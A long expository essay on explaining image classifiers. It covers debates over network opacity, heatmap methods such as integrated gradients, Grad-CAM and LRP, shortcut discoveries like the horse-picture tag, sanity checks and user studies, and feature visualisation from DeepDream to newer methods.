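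Given five photographs of each of two men, one gay and one straight, the last network correctly identified the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan replies that hormones don't explain how people pose for dating profiles. The melanoma and orientation classifiers are equally opaque, but the first can help doctors explain why a mole needs a biopsy, while the second can't explain sexual orientation. She concludes that the difference lies in how well scientific evidence links each model to what it is used to explain.

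Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that this comparison can't show that opacity is harmless. Three plants that get equally little water may grow differently because one gets more sun, but that doesn't make water unimportant. Räz and Beisbart also think the checkerboard is a poor comparison, because we know the rule that the coins follow. Nobody can state the rule that a classifier follows, and there are too many possible inputs to list its answer to each one. Even for black and white pictures of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs.

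If we don't know which features a network uses, its success may have nothing to do with what we want to understand. For example, if dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside moles that worry them, a network could do well by detecting rulers. Sullivan might say that this is just link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that removing that uncertainty would mean finding out how the network works, so the two problems can't be separated. That is often true, but in this case researchers could crop out the rulers and see whether the accuracy held up. If it did, the link would be stronger, but the network would be almost as opaque as before, because they still wouldn't know which signs in the skin it relied on.

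Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* later set out the conditions for understanding why a network's prediction is true. The network must contain a broadly correct explanation, such as a law or a cause, and the person must have good reason to accept it and be able to reason with it. Most attempts fail the first condition, because nobody knows whether the network contains an explanation.

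Weather forecasting shows why this is a different problem from the one Humphreys described. A conventional simulation takes far too many steps for anyone to follow, but its programmers built the laws of fluid motion into it, so we know it contains an explanation of the storm it predicts. A network trained on past weather may forecast almost as well or better, but no one can say whether it has learned anything like those laws. Strong evidence that it tracks the weather accurately wouldn't settle this, because it might be tracking only correlations. In one study, a network trained on the movements of the planets did recover Newton's law of gravitation, but only after the researchers had built in two of his other laws, which is an example of what Beisbart calls "explanation in, explanation out".

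People can still learn something from a network by changing one input and seeing whether the output changes. Knüsel and Baumberger did this with a simpler kind of machine learning model trained on climate data. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included the effect of human emissions. This supports the view that emissions cause warming, but only if the model is accurate and no other relevant factor changed at the same time.

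Opacity does least harm when a network only suggests where to look. Duede describes how mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the two were probably connected. They worked out which three geometric quantities mattered most to the network, used them to form a conjecture, then refined it and proved a theorem by ordinary means. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it doesn't matter that nobody can explain the network's predictions. Dermatologists could treat a melanoma classifier in the same way, as a hint that moles have some telling feature that doctors have missed, but someone would have to work out what the feature was before they could check it against biopsies.

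## Heatmaps: which parts of the image counted

A heatmap marks the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's decision about it. An engineer might use one if she suspects that a classifier labeled a white cat "Arctic fox" because of snow in the photograph. If the heatmap highlights the snow and not the cat, she has some evidence for her suspicion. The many methods for computing heatmaps differ in what they count as affecting a decision, so two correctly computed heatmaps can highlight different parts of the same photograph.

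### The plain gradient

The simplest method asks how much the score for a label would change if one pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, write this as

w = ∂S/∂I, calculated at the photograph I₀

where S is the score for the label and I is the image. Suppose that raising a pixel's red value by 1 would raise the cat score by 0.002, and that the same change in green or blue would lower it by 0.005 or 0.001. The method ignores the signs and takes the largest of the three, so the pixel's brightness in the heatmap is 0.005. The calculation is the one that engineers use in training, except that it asks about changes to the pixels instead of the weights.

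For the cat on the sofa, w is the list of 1,440,000 multipliers. Almost nobody would accept that list as an explanation, but a picture of the multipliers' sizes is often useful. Simonyan and colleagues used such pictures to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, although they had not trained their network on object locations. They missed the object in 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked locations.

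The gradient measures how much a small change to a pixel would change the score, which can be very different from how much the pixel contributed to it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, it is responsible for the whole output, but the gradient is zero. A cat's whiskers could likewise disappear from the heatmap because they had already raised the score as far as they could.

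### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, usually a black image, and gradually turns it into the photograph, collecting the gradients on the way. The credit for input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output, x is the photograph, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all photograph). In practice the computer averages the gradients at somewhere between 20 and 300 points.

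For example, the function F = x₁ × x₂ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 6 at the input (2, 3). Along the path between them, the inputs are 2α and 3α, with α going from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, or 3α, which averages 1.5. Multiplying this by 2, the distance x₁ has moved, gives a credit of 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying this by 3 also gives 3. The two credits add up to 6, the amount by which the output rose. Integrated gradients always add up to the change in output, whereas the plain gradients at the input, 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, add up to 5.

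The result depends on the baseline, however. If we start from (2, 0), where the output is also zero, x₁ doesn't change and gets no credit, while x₂ gets all 6. For the same reason, a black pixel gets no credit if the baseline is black, so a heatmap of a black cat may leave out fur that the network relied on.

Other methods divide the credit differently. If F is the smaller of two inputs, and they go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a method from the economics of cost sharing gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients was uniquely suitable in certain respects, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work produced counterexamples.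 Their paper gives sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. Wanting those conditions to hold is a good reason to use the method, but the conditions can't show that a network's decision has only one correct division of credit.

### Grad-CAM

Units late in a convolutional network respond to larger patterns than single pixels, and they still have positions in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build their heatmap from the last convolutional layer:

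αₖ = (1/Z) × the sum over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, the sum over all channels of αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the label's score, Aₖ(i, j) is the response of channel k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. The first line gives each channel one weight, its average effect on the score. The second adds up the weighted responses at each position and sets negative totals to zero. Suppose one channel has a weight of 0.5 and another −0.2. Where their responses are 8 and 5, the heatmap shows 4 − 1 = 3. Where the responses are 0 and 10, the total is −2, so the heatmap shows zero.

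The heatmap is coarse. In the VGG networks it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog in which the heatmap for "tiger cat" covers the cat but not the dog. They admit that the heatmap doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The resulting image picked out the cat's stripes, ears and eyes. But the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, and later tests raised serious doubts about whether its pictures depend on what the network has learned.

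### The tag on the horse pictures

The most famous discovery made with heatmaps concerns horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that turns small patches of a picture into a long list of statistics. Both classifiers scored very well on the test images. The researchers made heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a label's score and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share.

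For some horse pictures, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag in that corner naming the picture's source, which nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" response but hardly affected the deep network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

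The deep network was not the Clever Hans in this case, but it had a fault of its own. It accepted only square images, so the engineers had padded the edges of the others. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use this as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the fault when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 labels. They found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

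### Clever Hans without labels

A network trained to predict the label "horse" will use whatever predicts it, but Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found the same fault in networks trained without labels. Engineers use these networks to turn pictures into general-purpose lists of numbers, then train small classifiers on the lists. The researchers extended LRP to pairs of pictures, to show which parts made a network treat the two as similar.

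One of the networks, PubMedCLIP, was trained on medical images. It treated two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had writing on them. A classifier built on this network detected COVID-19 with 88.6% accuracy, giving equal weight to the groups with and without the disease. But on X-rays from the more varied of its two sources, it wrongly flagged 40% of patients without the disease.

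Ordinary photographs gave similar results. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text, rated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. Two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in photographs of fish and hardly at all to the fish.

| Network | Task | Original accuracy | Changed pictures | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
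| CLIP | types of truck | 85.0% | a logo on every picture | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | types of fish | 82.2% | only pictures with people | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | types of fish | 83.1% | only pictures with people | 75.6% |

The drops are modest, so these networks use more than logos and people. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training tasks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and they can often do this by relying on a person in the middle. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture helps it do so. The fault is also harder to contain than the horse tag, because every classifier built on such a network can inherit it.

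### Would an untrained network give the same heatmap?

These discoveries are reliable only if the heatmap reflects what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and compared the heatmaps at each stage. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their heatmaps with those of normally trained networks. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

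| Method | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| plain gradient | the heatmap changed substantially | pass |
| Grad-CAM | the heatmap changed | pass |
| guided backpropagation | almost no change with random weights | fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | almost no change with random weights | fail |
| integrated gradients | the signs changed, but the object stayed visible | mixed |

Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph shows through, and a bird is still visible after the learned weights in several layers have been replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. People see the bird's outline in a heatmap and assume that the network used it.

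Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that an explanation should depend on the weights but object to ranking methods by this test. A method scores higher the more its heatmap changes, so one that returned pure noise would score very well. Some similarity should also remain when only the later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a faithful heatmap should leave it dark both before and after the randomization. In their own tests, they blurred parts of the picture and recorded the effect on the output, and guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient. They also cite evidence that integrated gradients passes the randomization test if one keeps the plus and minus signs.

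The objection about noise is sound, and a newer version of the test partly addresses it. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes this version, which measures the heatmap's complexity before and after randomising the whole network, then calculates the relative increase. A heatmap of pure noise should score about zero, because randomising the network leaves it no more complex than before.

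Recent results confirm that a heatmap's appearance is a poor guide to whether it depends on what the network has learned. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose heatmaps look like an edge detector's output, but when the researchers randomised the network, the regions marked before and after overlapped by only about 4%. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a heatmap that seemed almost unchanged by one common measure, at 0.963 out of 1, although the brightest tenths of the two versions overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would give. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind heatmaps and finds that they can differ clearly between a trained and a randomised network even when the heatmaps look alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the original tests as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right.

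### Newer networks

Researchers developed most of these methods on convolutional networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, seven of which were types of vision transformer. The methods ranked differently from network to network. The average correlation between rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order on every network.

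A popular test checks whether the brightest point of the heatmap lies inside a box drawn around the object. Grad-CAM got a perfect score on three of the transformers, but only 0.55 on another, where a random point would have scored 0.61. Even the perfect scores mean little, because the boxes are large and central. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed blob in the middle of every picture scores about as high as the test allows. In the larger comparison, the researchers used exact outlines instead, and none of the six methods they checked put more than 60% of its heatmap on the object.

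That last figure is hard to interpret, because if a network recognised cats by their sofas, a faithful heatmap would mark the sofa and fail the test. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that such tests can't distinguish a bad heatmap from a good heatmap of a bad network. The blob is stronger evidence, because it gets a top score without depending on any network.

### Do heatmaps help people?

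A heatmap that explains a network should help people predict what the network will do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed 64 people 14 photographs and asked whether a network would detect the cat or horse in each. Each photograph came with 12 similar ones, including some where the network had succeeded and some where it had failed. Half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps for these examples, and everyone earned 50 pence for each correct prediction.

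People with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time and those without were right 55.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The gain is less than one extra correct answer per 14 photographs, and the statistical evidence for it is weak (p = 0.045). Heatmaps did lead people to mention the highlighted features, but you can know that a network used the rails under one train without knowing whether it will detect the next train.

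Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 such studies and found some benefits, many null results and some cases in which heatmaps made people perform worse. Heatmaps helped people judge the network more often than they helped them classify the picture. When people were judging the network, heatmaps usually helped only if it had made a mistake. The choice of heatmap method made little difference, so better methods alone may not help much.

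Heatmaps can also persuade people for the wrong reasons. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 people heatmaps from two networks that had given the same correct answers, and on average the participants rated the more accurate network as more reliable. They also did so when the heatmaps came from guided backpropagation, a method whose heatmaps barely change when the network's weights are random. The two networks had different designs, and participants may have been responding to that difference rather than to what either network had learned.

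### Where, not what

If a heatmap is bright over a cat's face, the network may have responded to the arrangement of eyes, nose and ears or to the texture of the fur, since both are in the same place. Müller points out that heatmaps show where a network is attending but not what it does with the information there. A sharper heatmap might not separate shape from texture, because the outline of an ear is also where the fur ends.

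Heatmaps are therefore better at exposing a bad reason than at establishing a good one. If the lower left corner of a photograph drove the decision, the reason was bad whatever the classifier detected there, because nothing in that corner could make the animal in the middle a horse. A bright patch on the horse could reflect a good reason or a bad one, such as a response to brown leather. Even for the corner, the heatmap alone was not enough, and it took cutting and pasting the tag to confirm the bad reason.

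A classifier can use the same part of an image for a good reason or a bad one, and a heatmap may not show which. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hair. The heatmaps didn't show that the network was using gender. The researchers worked that out from its mistakes, such as calling female doctors nurses, and from the training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training pictures by gender, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%.

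Kauffmann and colleagues found a subtler case in a program that detects faulty products by comparing photographs with pictures of good ones. Its heatmaps mostly marked the actual defects, but the program wrongly relied heavily on very fine detail. When they switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%.

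A heatmap can look right even when the decision is wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that a network was more than 99.99% confident it showed an airliner and gave "tiger cat" and "boxer" probabilities of almost zero. Grad-CAM heatmaps for those two labels still marked the correct animals. They present this as a sign that the method is robust, and it does suggest that the network still held information about the animals. But a sensible heatmap for "cat" is no evidence that the network would call the picture a cat, let alone that it understands why it is one.

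A bright patch on the cat's face doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the face or the fur. To find out, researchers have to change one and keep the other, as Geirhos and colleagues did when they put elephant skin texture on the shape of a cat, or find out what the units that respond there detect.

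## Images made to show what a network is looking for

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, creates a new image that activates one unit or label as strongly as possible. People then look at the image to work out what the unit or label responds to. Unlike a heatmap, this method doesn't need a photograph.

### From noise to a picture

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a target, such as a unit or the score for "cat".
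2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the target's value.
4. Shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the fourth step as

x ← x + η × ∂f/∂x

where x is the image, f is the target's value and η sets the size of the step. The simplest heatmaps display the same gradient, but here the computer uses it to change the image.

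Suppose a unit detects edges by subtracting the brightness of a left-hand pixel from the brightness of its right-hand neighbour. The gradient is −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right. If the noise gives them values of 120 and 125, the unit's response is 5. With a step size η of 10, one step changes the values to 110 and 135, and the response rises to 25. After twelve steps the values are 0 and 245, a sharp edge that was not in the noise. For a unit deep in a network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the computer must recalculate it at each step. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 steps for most of its images.

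The image also depends on the target, which for a label can be either its score or its softmax probability. In the earlier example, scores of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and ship gave "cat" a probability of 0.84. Lowering the dog and ship scores by 3 each would raise that to 0.99 without making the image any more like a cat. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by raising the score, though they weren't sure that this effect was the reason.

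### Why the image needs a penalty

If the computer maximises only the target's value, it usually produces fine-grained, meaningless noise that excites the unit very strongly. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same problem in a more recent use of the technique and compares the patterns to adversarial examples. Nobody fully understands why these patterns form. Olah and colleagues think pooling and convolutions that skip positions are partly responsible, because both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

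Researchers therefore maximise something like

activation − λ × unnaturalness

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *SALVE* (2025), for example, describes a method that penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. The second penalty makes the image smoother.

The penalty can also determine what the picture shows. Suppose only three images are possible, and the penalty measures their roughness:

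| Image | Activation | Roughness | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine noise | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| sharply drawn fur | 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| smooth cat's face | 30 | 8 | 30 | 26 | 22 |

Suppose an image generated to activate a unit shows noise with no penalty, fur with a moderate penalty and a face with a strong one. A researcher could conclude that the unit detects texture or shape depending on the strength of the penalty, which is not a property of the network. Real penalties have this effect to some extent, since those that remove noise also weaken genuine edges.

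Some of the noise may be meaningful. If a unit relies on the invisible but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, the penalty removes part of what the unit responds to and leaves the part that people can recognise.

Another way to keep the image natural is to shift, rotate and resize it slightly at random before each step, as Olah and colleagues did, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A further option is to search only among images that a separate image generator can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it unclear which details come from the network and which from the generator.

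Instead of generating an image, researchers could collect the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. Olah and colleagues argue that generating images by optimisation has an advantage, because it separates what causes the response from what merely accompanies it. For example, photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the rest of the dog, but a generated image could show the eyes alone.

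A single image can mislead. One showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Generating several images at once and rewarding them for being different produced some without eyes, but all showed fur. Photographs that strongly activated the unit broadly confirmed that it detected fur, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. But rewarding difference can add irrelevant details, and some units respond to several unrelated things.

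### DeepDream

The technique became famous in June 2015, when *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, showed strange pictures of clouds full of animals. The three researchers had started from ordinary photographs instead of noise and targeted a whole layer instead of one unit. People now call this version DeepDream.

DeepDream maximises the sum of the squares of all the responses in a layer of the network. The gradient of a² is 2a, so changes to the image that raise the strongest responses get the most weight. If a bird detector responds to a patch of cloud at 5 and a fish detector responds at 1, the computer gives a weight of 10 to changes that raise the bird detector's response and 2 to changes that raise the fish detector's. After one step the patch looks slightly more like a bird, which strengthens the bird detector's response and increases its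 weight in the next step. Over many steps, the patch becomes a detailed bird.

The result depends on the photograph and the training. Mordvintsev and colleagues got mostly animals from a network trained mostly on pictures of animals, and horizons in the photographs tended to fill with towers. Lower layers produced brushstrokes and simple ornaments. The pictures show what sort of patterns a layer can detect, but they don't show that the network would classify the original photograph as a bird, since a very weak response is enough to start the process.

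### The dumbbells that came with arms

The same post includes four images made to show what a network had learned about dumbbells. All four show dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell", and suggested that perhaps none of its training photographs showed a dumbbell without an arm.

The arms are good evidence that something about arms raised the network's score for "dumbbell". The images were subject only to a mild constraint, such as requiring neighbouring pixels to be similar, which can't produce an arm by itself. If the researchers had used an image generator trained on photographs, the generator could have added the arms even if the network ignored them.

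But the images don't show how much the arms mattered. Optimisation includes anything that raises the score, even slightly. Suppose a dumbbell adds 10 points and an arm adds 2. The best image has both and scores 12, but a dumbbell on a rack would still score 10 and an empty-handed arm only 2. The image would look much the same if the arm added 9 points. In the first case the network sensibly scores a dumbbell a little higher in a familiar setting, but in the second it might label a bare arm "dumbbell".

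The suggestion about the training photographs is also only a guess. The post doesn't report how many of them contain the cue, and a network can learn a cue that doesn't appear in every photograph. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) found a bird feeder in only about 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%. That was enough for several networks to label some pictures of feeders "hummingbird" when no bird was present.

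The claim about the essence of a dumbbell goes furthest beyond the evidence. Someone asked to draw a picture that would make everyone think of a fishing rod might draw an angler holding one, without believing that the angler is part of the rod. Knowing that people lift dumbbells with their arms is part of understanding what a dumbbell is. Treating the arm as part of the dumbbell, or as a substitute for it, would count against the network. An image can't show whether the network does this, because an arm looks the same whether the network treats it as part of the dumbbell or as something that often appears with one. A plain classifier may not make this distinction anyway, since in either case the arm simply adds to the score for "dumbbell".

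Researchers can test the question these images raise with photographs of dumbbells on a rack and of arms lifting something else. Neuhaus and colleagues ran this kind of test for many other labels. They looked for combinations of units that contributed to a label and generated an image for each, starting from plain grey. They used a network trained to resist adversarial changes, because an ordinary one would have produced noise. One image for "hummingbird" showed a feeder and no bird. They then searched millions of real photographs for ones that contained the suspicious feature but not the object.

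Four networks all labelled some photographs of feeders "hummingbird", some of graffiti "freight car" and some of eucalyptus "koala". Some of the feeders had bees on them, and "bee" is also an ImageNet label. The researchers selected photographs that the networks got wrong, so these examples show that such a cue can be enough to produce the label, but not how often it does. They identified 322 of these shortcuts, affecting 233 of the thousand labels. Because different networks shared the shortcuts, the researchers attribute them more to the training photographs than to any particular network.

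"Dumbbell" is one of the hundred labels in the test collection, so networks do give that label to some pictures without dumbbells, but arms may not be the cause. *SpurLens* (2025) tested possible misleading cues for the same labels on five vision-language models. The strongest cues for dumbbells included a kettlebell, a yoga block and a fitness tracker, and arms didn't come first for any model. The 2015 network may still have relied on arms, since it was a different kind of model. Arms also may not have been tested, because a language model proposed the list of cues.

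Mordvintsev and colleagues also hoped that visualisation would help engineers correct such faults, and Neuhaus and colleagues had some success with this. They removed each identified shortcut's contribution to the label's score without retraining the network. Their network had given a real photograph of the object a higher probability than a picture with only the shortcut about 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The change raised this to about 76% and lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

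### Do the images help people predict a unit's response?

If a generated image shows what a unit detects, people who have seen it should be able to predict which photographs will excite the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) on units throughout Inception-V1, a convolutional network that many visualisation studies use. Participants saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly.

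People shown images made by Olah and colleagues' method were right 82% of the time, compared with 92% for people shown ordinary photographs as examples, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. People shown the photographs were also more confident and answered almost four seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than other people, and choosing units that were supposed to be especially easy to interpret made no significant difference.

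The photographs had one advantage, since people had to make predictions about photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of these methods is to explain how networks handle natural images. Their reply is reasonable, but the test also rewards people for noticing things that merely appear alongside whatever makes the unit respond. If a unit detects dogs' eyes, someone who has seen nine photographs of dogs can choose the new photograph with a dog in it without thinking about eyes.

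Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. They placed one patch where it reduced the unit's response most and the other where it reduced it least. People had to say which copy still excited the unit more. To choose well, they had to know which part of the photograph mattered to the unit.

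| What people had to predict | No examples | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| which of two photographs excites the unit | about 50% | 82% | 92% |
| the same, after seeing only one example | not tested | about 65% | 73% |
| which covered photograph excites it more | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

In the last test, generated images were no better than photographs, though they should have been better if they isolate causes, as Olah and colleagues argued. Always choosing the copy where the main object was less covered would have scored 63%. The two researchers who led the study also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers. The square patches were all the same size and may often have missed the exact part that mattered, which would have limited everyone's score.

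These images give people some information about the unit, since they raise accuracy from chance to 82%. But there is no evidence here for the special advantage that was supposed to justify making them.

### Do networks process them like photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for an explanation inside Inception-V1. If a generated image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do in the layers before the label. They generated ten images for each of ten labels and compared the activations these images produced with those produced by photographs, layer by layer. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when the same units are strongly active for both images.

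They put the results on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs with the same label and 0 is the similarity between photographs with different labels:

(generated image and photograph − different labels) / (same label − different labels)

For example, if the three correlations in a layer were 0.32, 0.30 and 0.50, in the order of the formula, the result would be 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. The generated image would resemble a photograph of a cat only slightly more than a photograph of a pizza does.

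The results were close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference is expected in the earliest layers, which respond to colours and edges, but the results were also poor in middle layers that Olah and colleagues had described as detecting parts of objects. The researchers also checked whether any unusual image would do as badly, and it seemed not. Photographs of things outside ImageNet's thousand labels still resembled others of their own kind much more closely, except in the last few layers.

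Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That is too strong if it means that the generated images show nothing relevant, since people can use them to make predictions. The comparison covers whole layers, so a generated image could fail it because of strange colours and repeated patterns, even if it also contained a feature that the unit normally uses. The test also covered only label units in one network. But it does show that the network can reach a high score for "cat" in a very different way from usual, which is a good reason not to treat the generated image as a record of how the network recognises cats.

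Passing the check wouldn't be enough either. The researchers imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A realistic generated image of a cow on grass could pass even if the unit responded only to the grass. Similarly, a realistic dumbbell with a realistic arm could pass without showing which of them the network used. The researchers also show that someone can alter a network so that its visualisations are completely misleading while its answers to photographs hardly change.

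### What the highest point leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about when visualisation is guaranteed to work. They assume an ideal method that finds the images with the highest and lowest possible responses and gives both values exactly. They then ask how well anyone could use this information to predict the response to another image.

A person who ignored the images and always guessed halfway between the two values could never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no way of using the images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any unit there is another possible unit with the same two images and values but very different responses in between.

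A picture with a single pixel is enough to see why. Let x be its brightness, from 0 to 1, and compare two units that a ReLU network can easily compute:

f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

g(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

The functions f and g both return 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one, so their visualisations could be identical. For a grey pixel with x = 0.5, however, f returns 0 and g returns 1. Anyone who knows only the values at the extremes would have to make the same guess for both functions at x = 0.5, and that guess would be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

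If the unit is known to be a weighted sum and the image has one pixel, the unit's lowest and highest responses, with the images that produce them, are enough to determine its other responses, because only one straight line passes through two points. With two pixels, they may not be enough. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a lowest value of 0 at (0, 1) and a highest value of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first returns 1 and the second returns 0. Guaranteeing a correct prediction for other images requires strong additional knowledge, such as a tight limit on how quickly the response can change between similar images.

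The theorem covers the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how many trained units behave like these examples. Similar reasoning applies to the photographs that excite a unit most, yet people predicted responses very well from those. The theorem shows that a generated image alone can't prove an interpretation of a unit correct, so researchers need other evidence, such as the unit's responses to photographs that excite it moderately or not at all. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

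### More realistic images

Newer methods produce much clearer pictures. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) record how strongly a set of real photographs excites the channels in several layers, then adjust the generated image until it produces a similar spread of responses, rather than maximising a response. If a real photograph of a dog excites an eye detector strongly in two places, an image covered in eyes will no longer score well.

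Researchers tested VITAL's images by using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to identify what they showed. For a standard convolutional network, CLIP identified 67% of VITAL's images correctly, compared with 13% for MACO, a leading method from 2023, and 69% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images were also easier to recognise.

But an image can be easy to recognise without showing what the network relies on. VITAL takes its targets from real photographs, so if most photographs of dumbbells include arms, it will tend to add arms even when they don't affect the network's dumbbell score. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem for units inside the network by giving more weight to responses that contribute to the chosen unit. An image made for a unit that detects birds' beaks should then not be full of grass just because birds often stand on it. The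 weighting uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a heatmap method, so the images depend partly on how well that method works.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that earlier methods, including VITAL, give images that are either too unnatural for people to interpret or poor evidence of what the network detects. Instead of looking for one best image, they draw samples from the distribution

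q(x) = p(x) × exp(β × s(x)) / Z

where p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, s(x) is the response being studied, β sets how much the response counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 1% of natural images produce a response of 3 and the rest produce 0. With β at 2, the first group's weight is 0.01 × e⁶, or about 4.03, and the second group's is 0.99, so about 80% of the samples come from the first group. With β at 0, the samples are just ordinary natural images.

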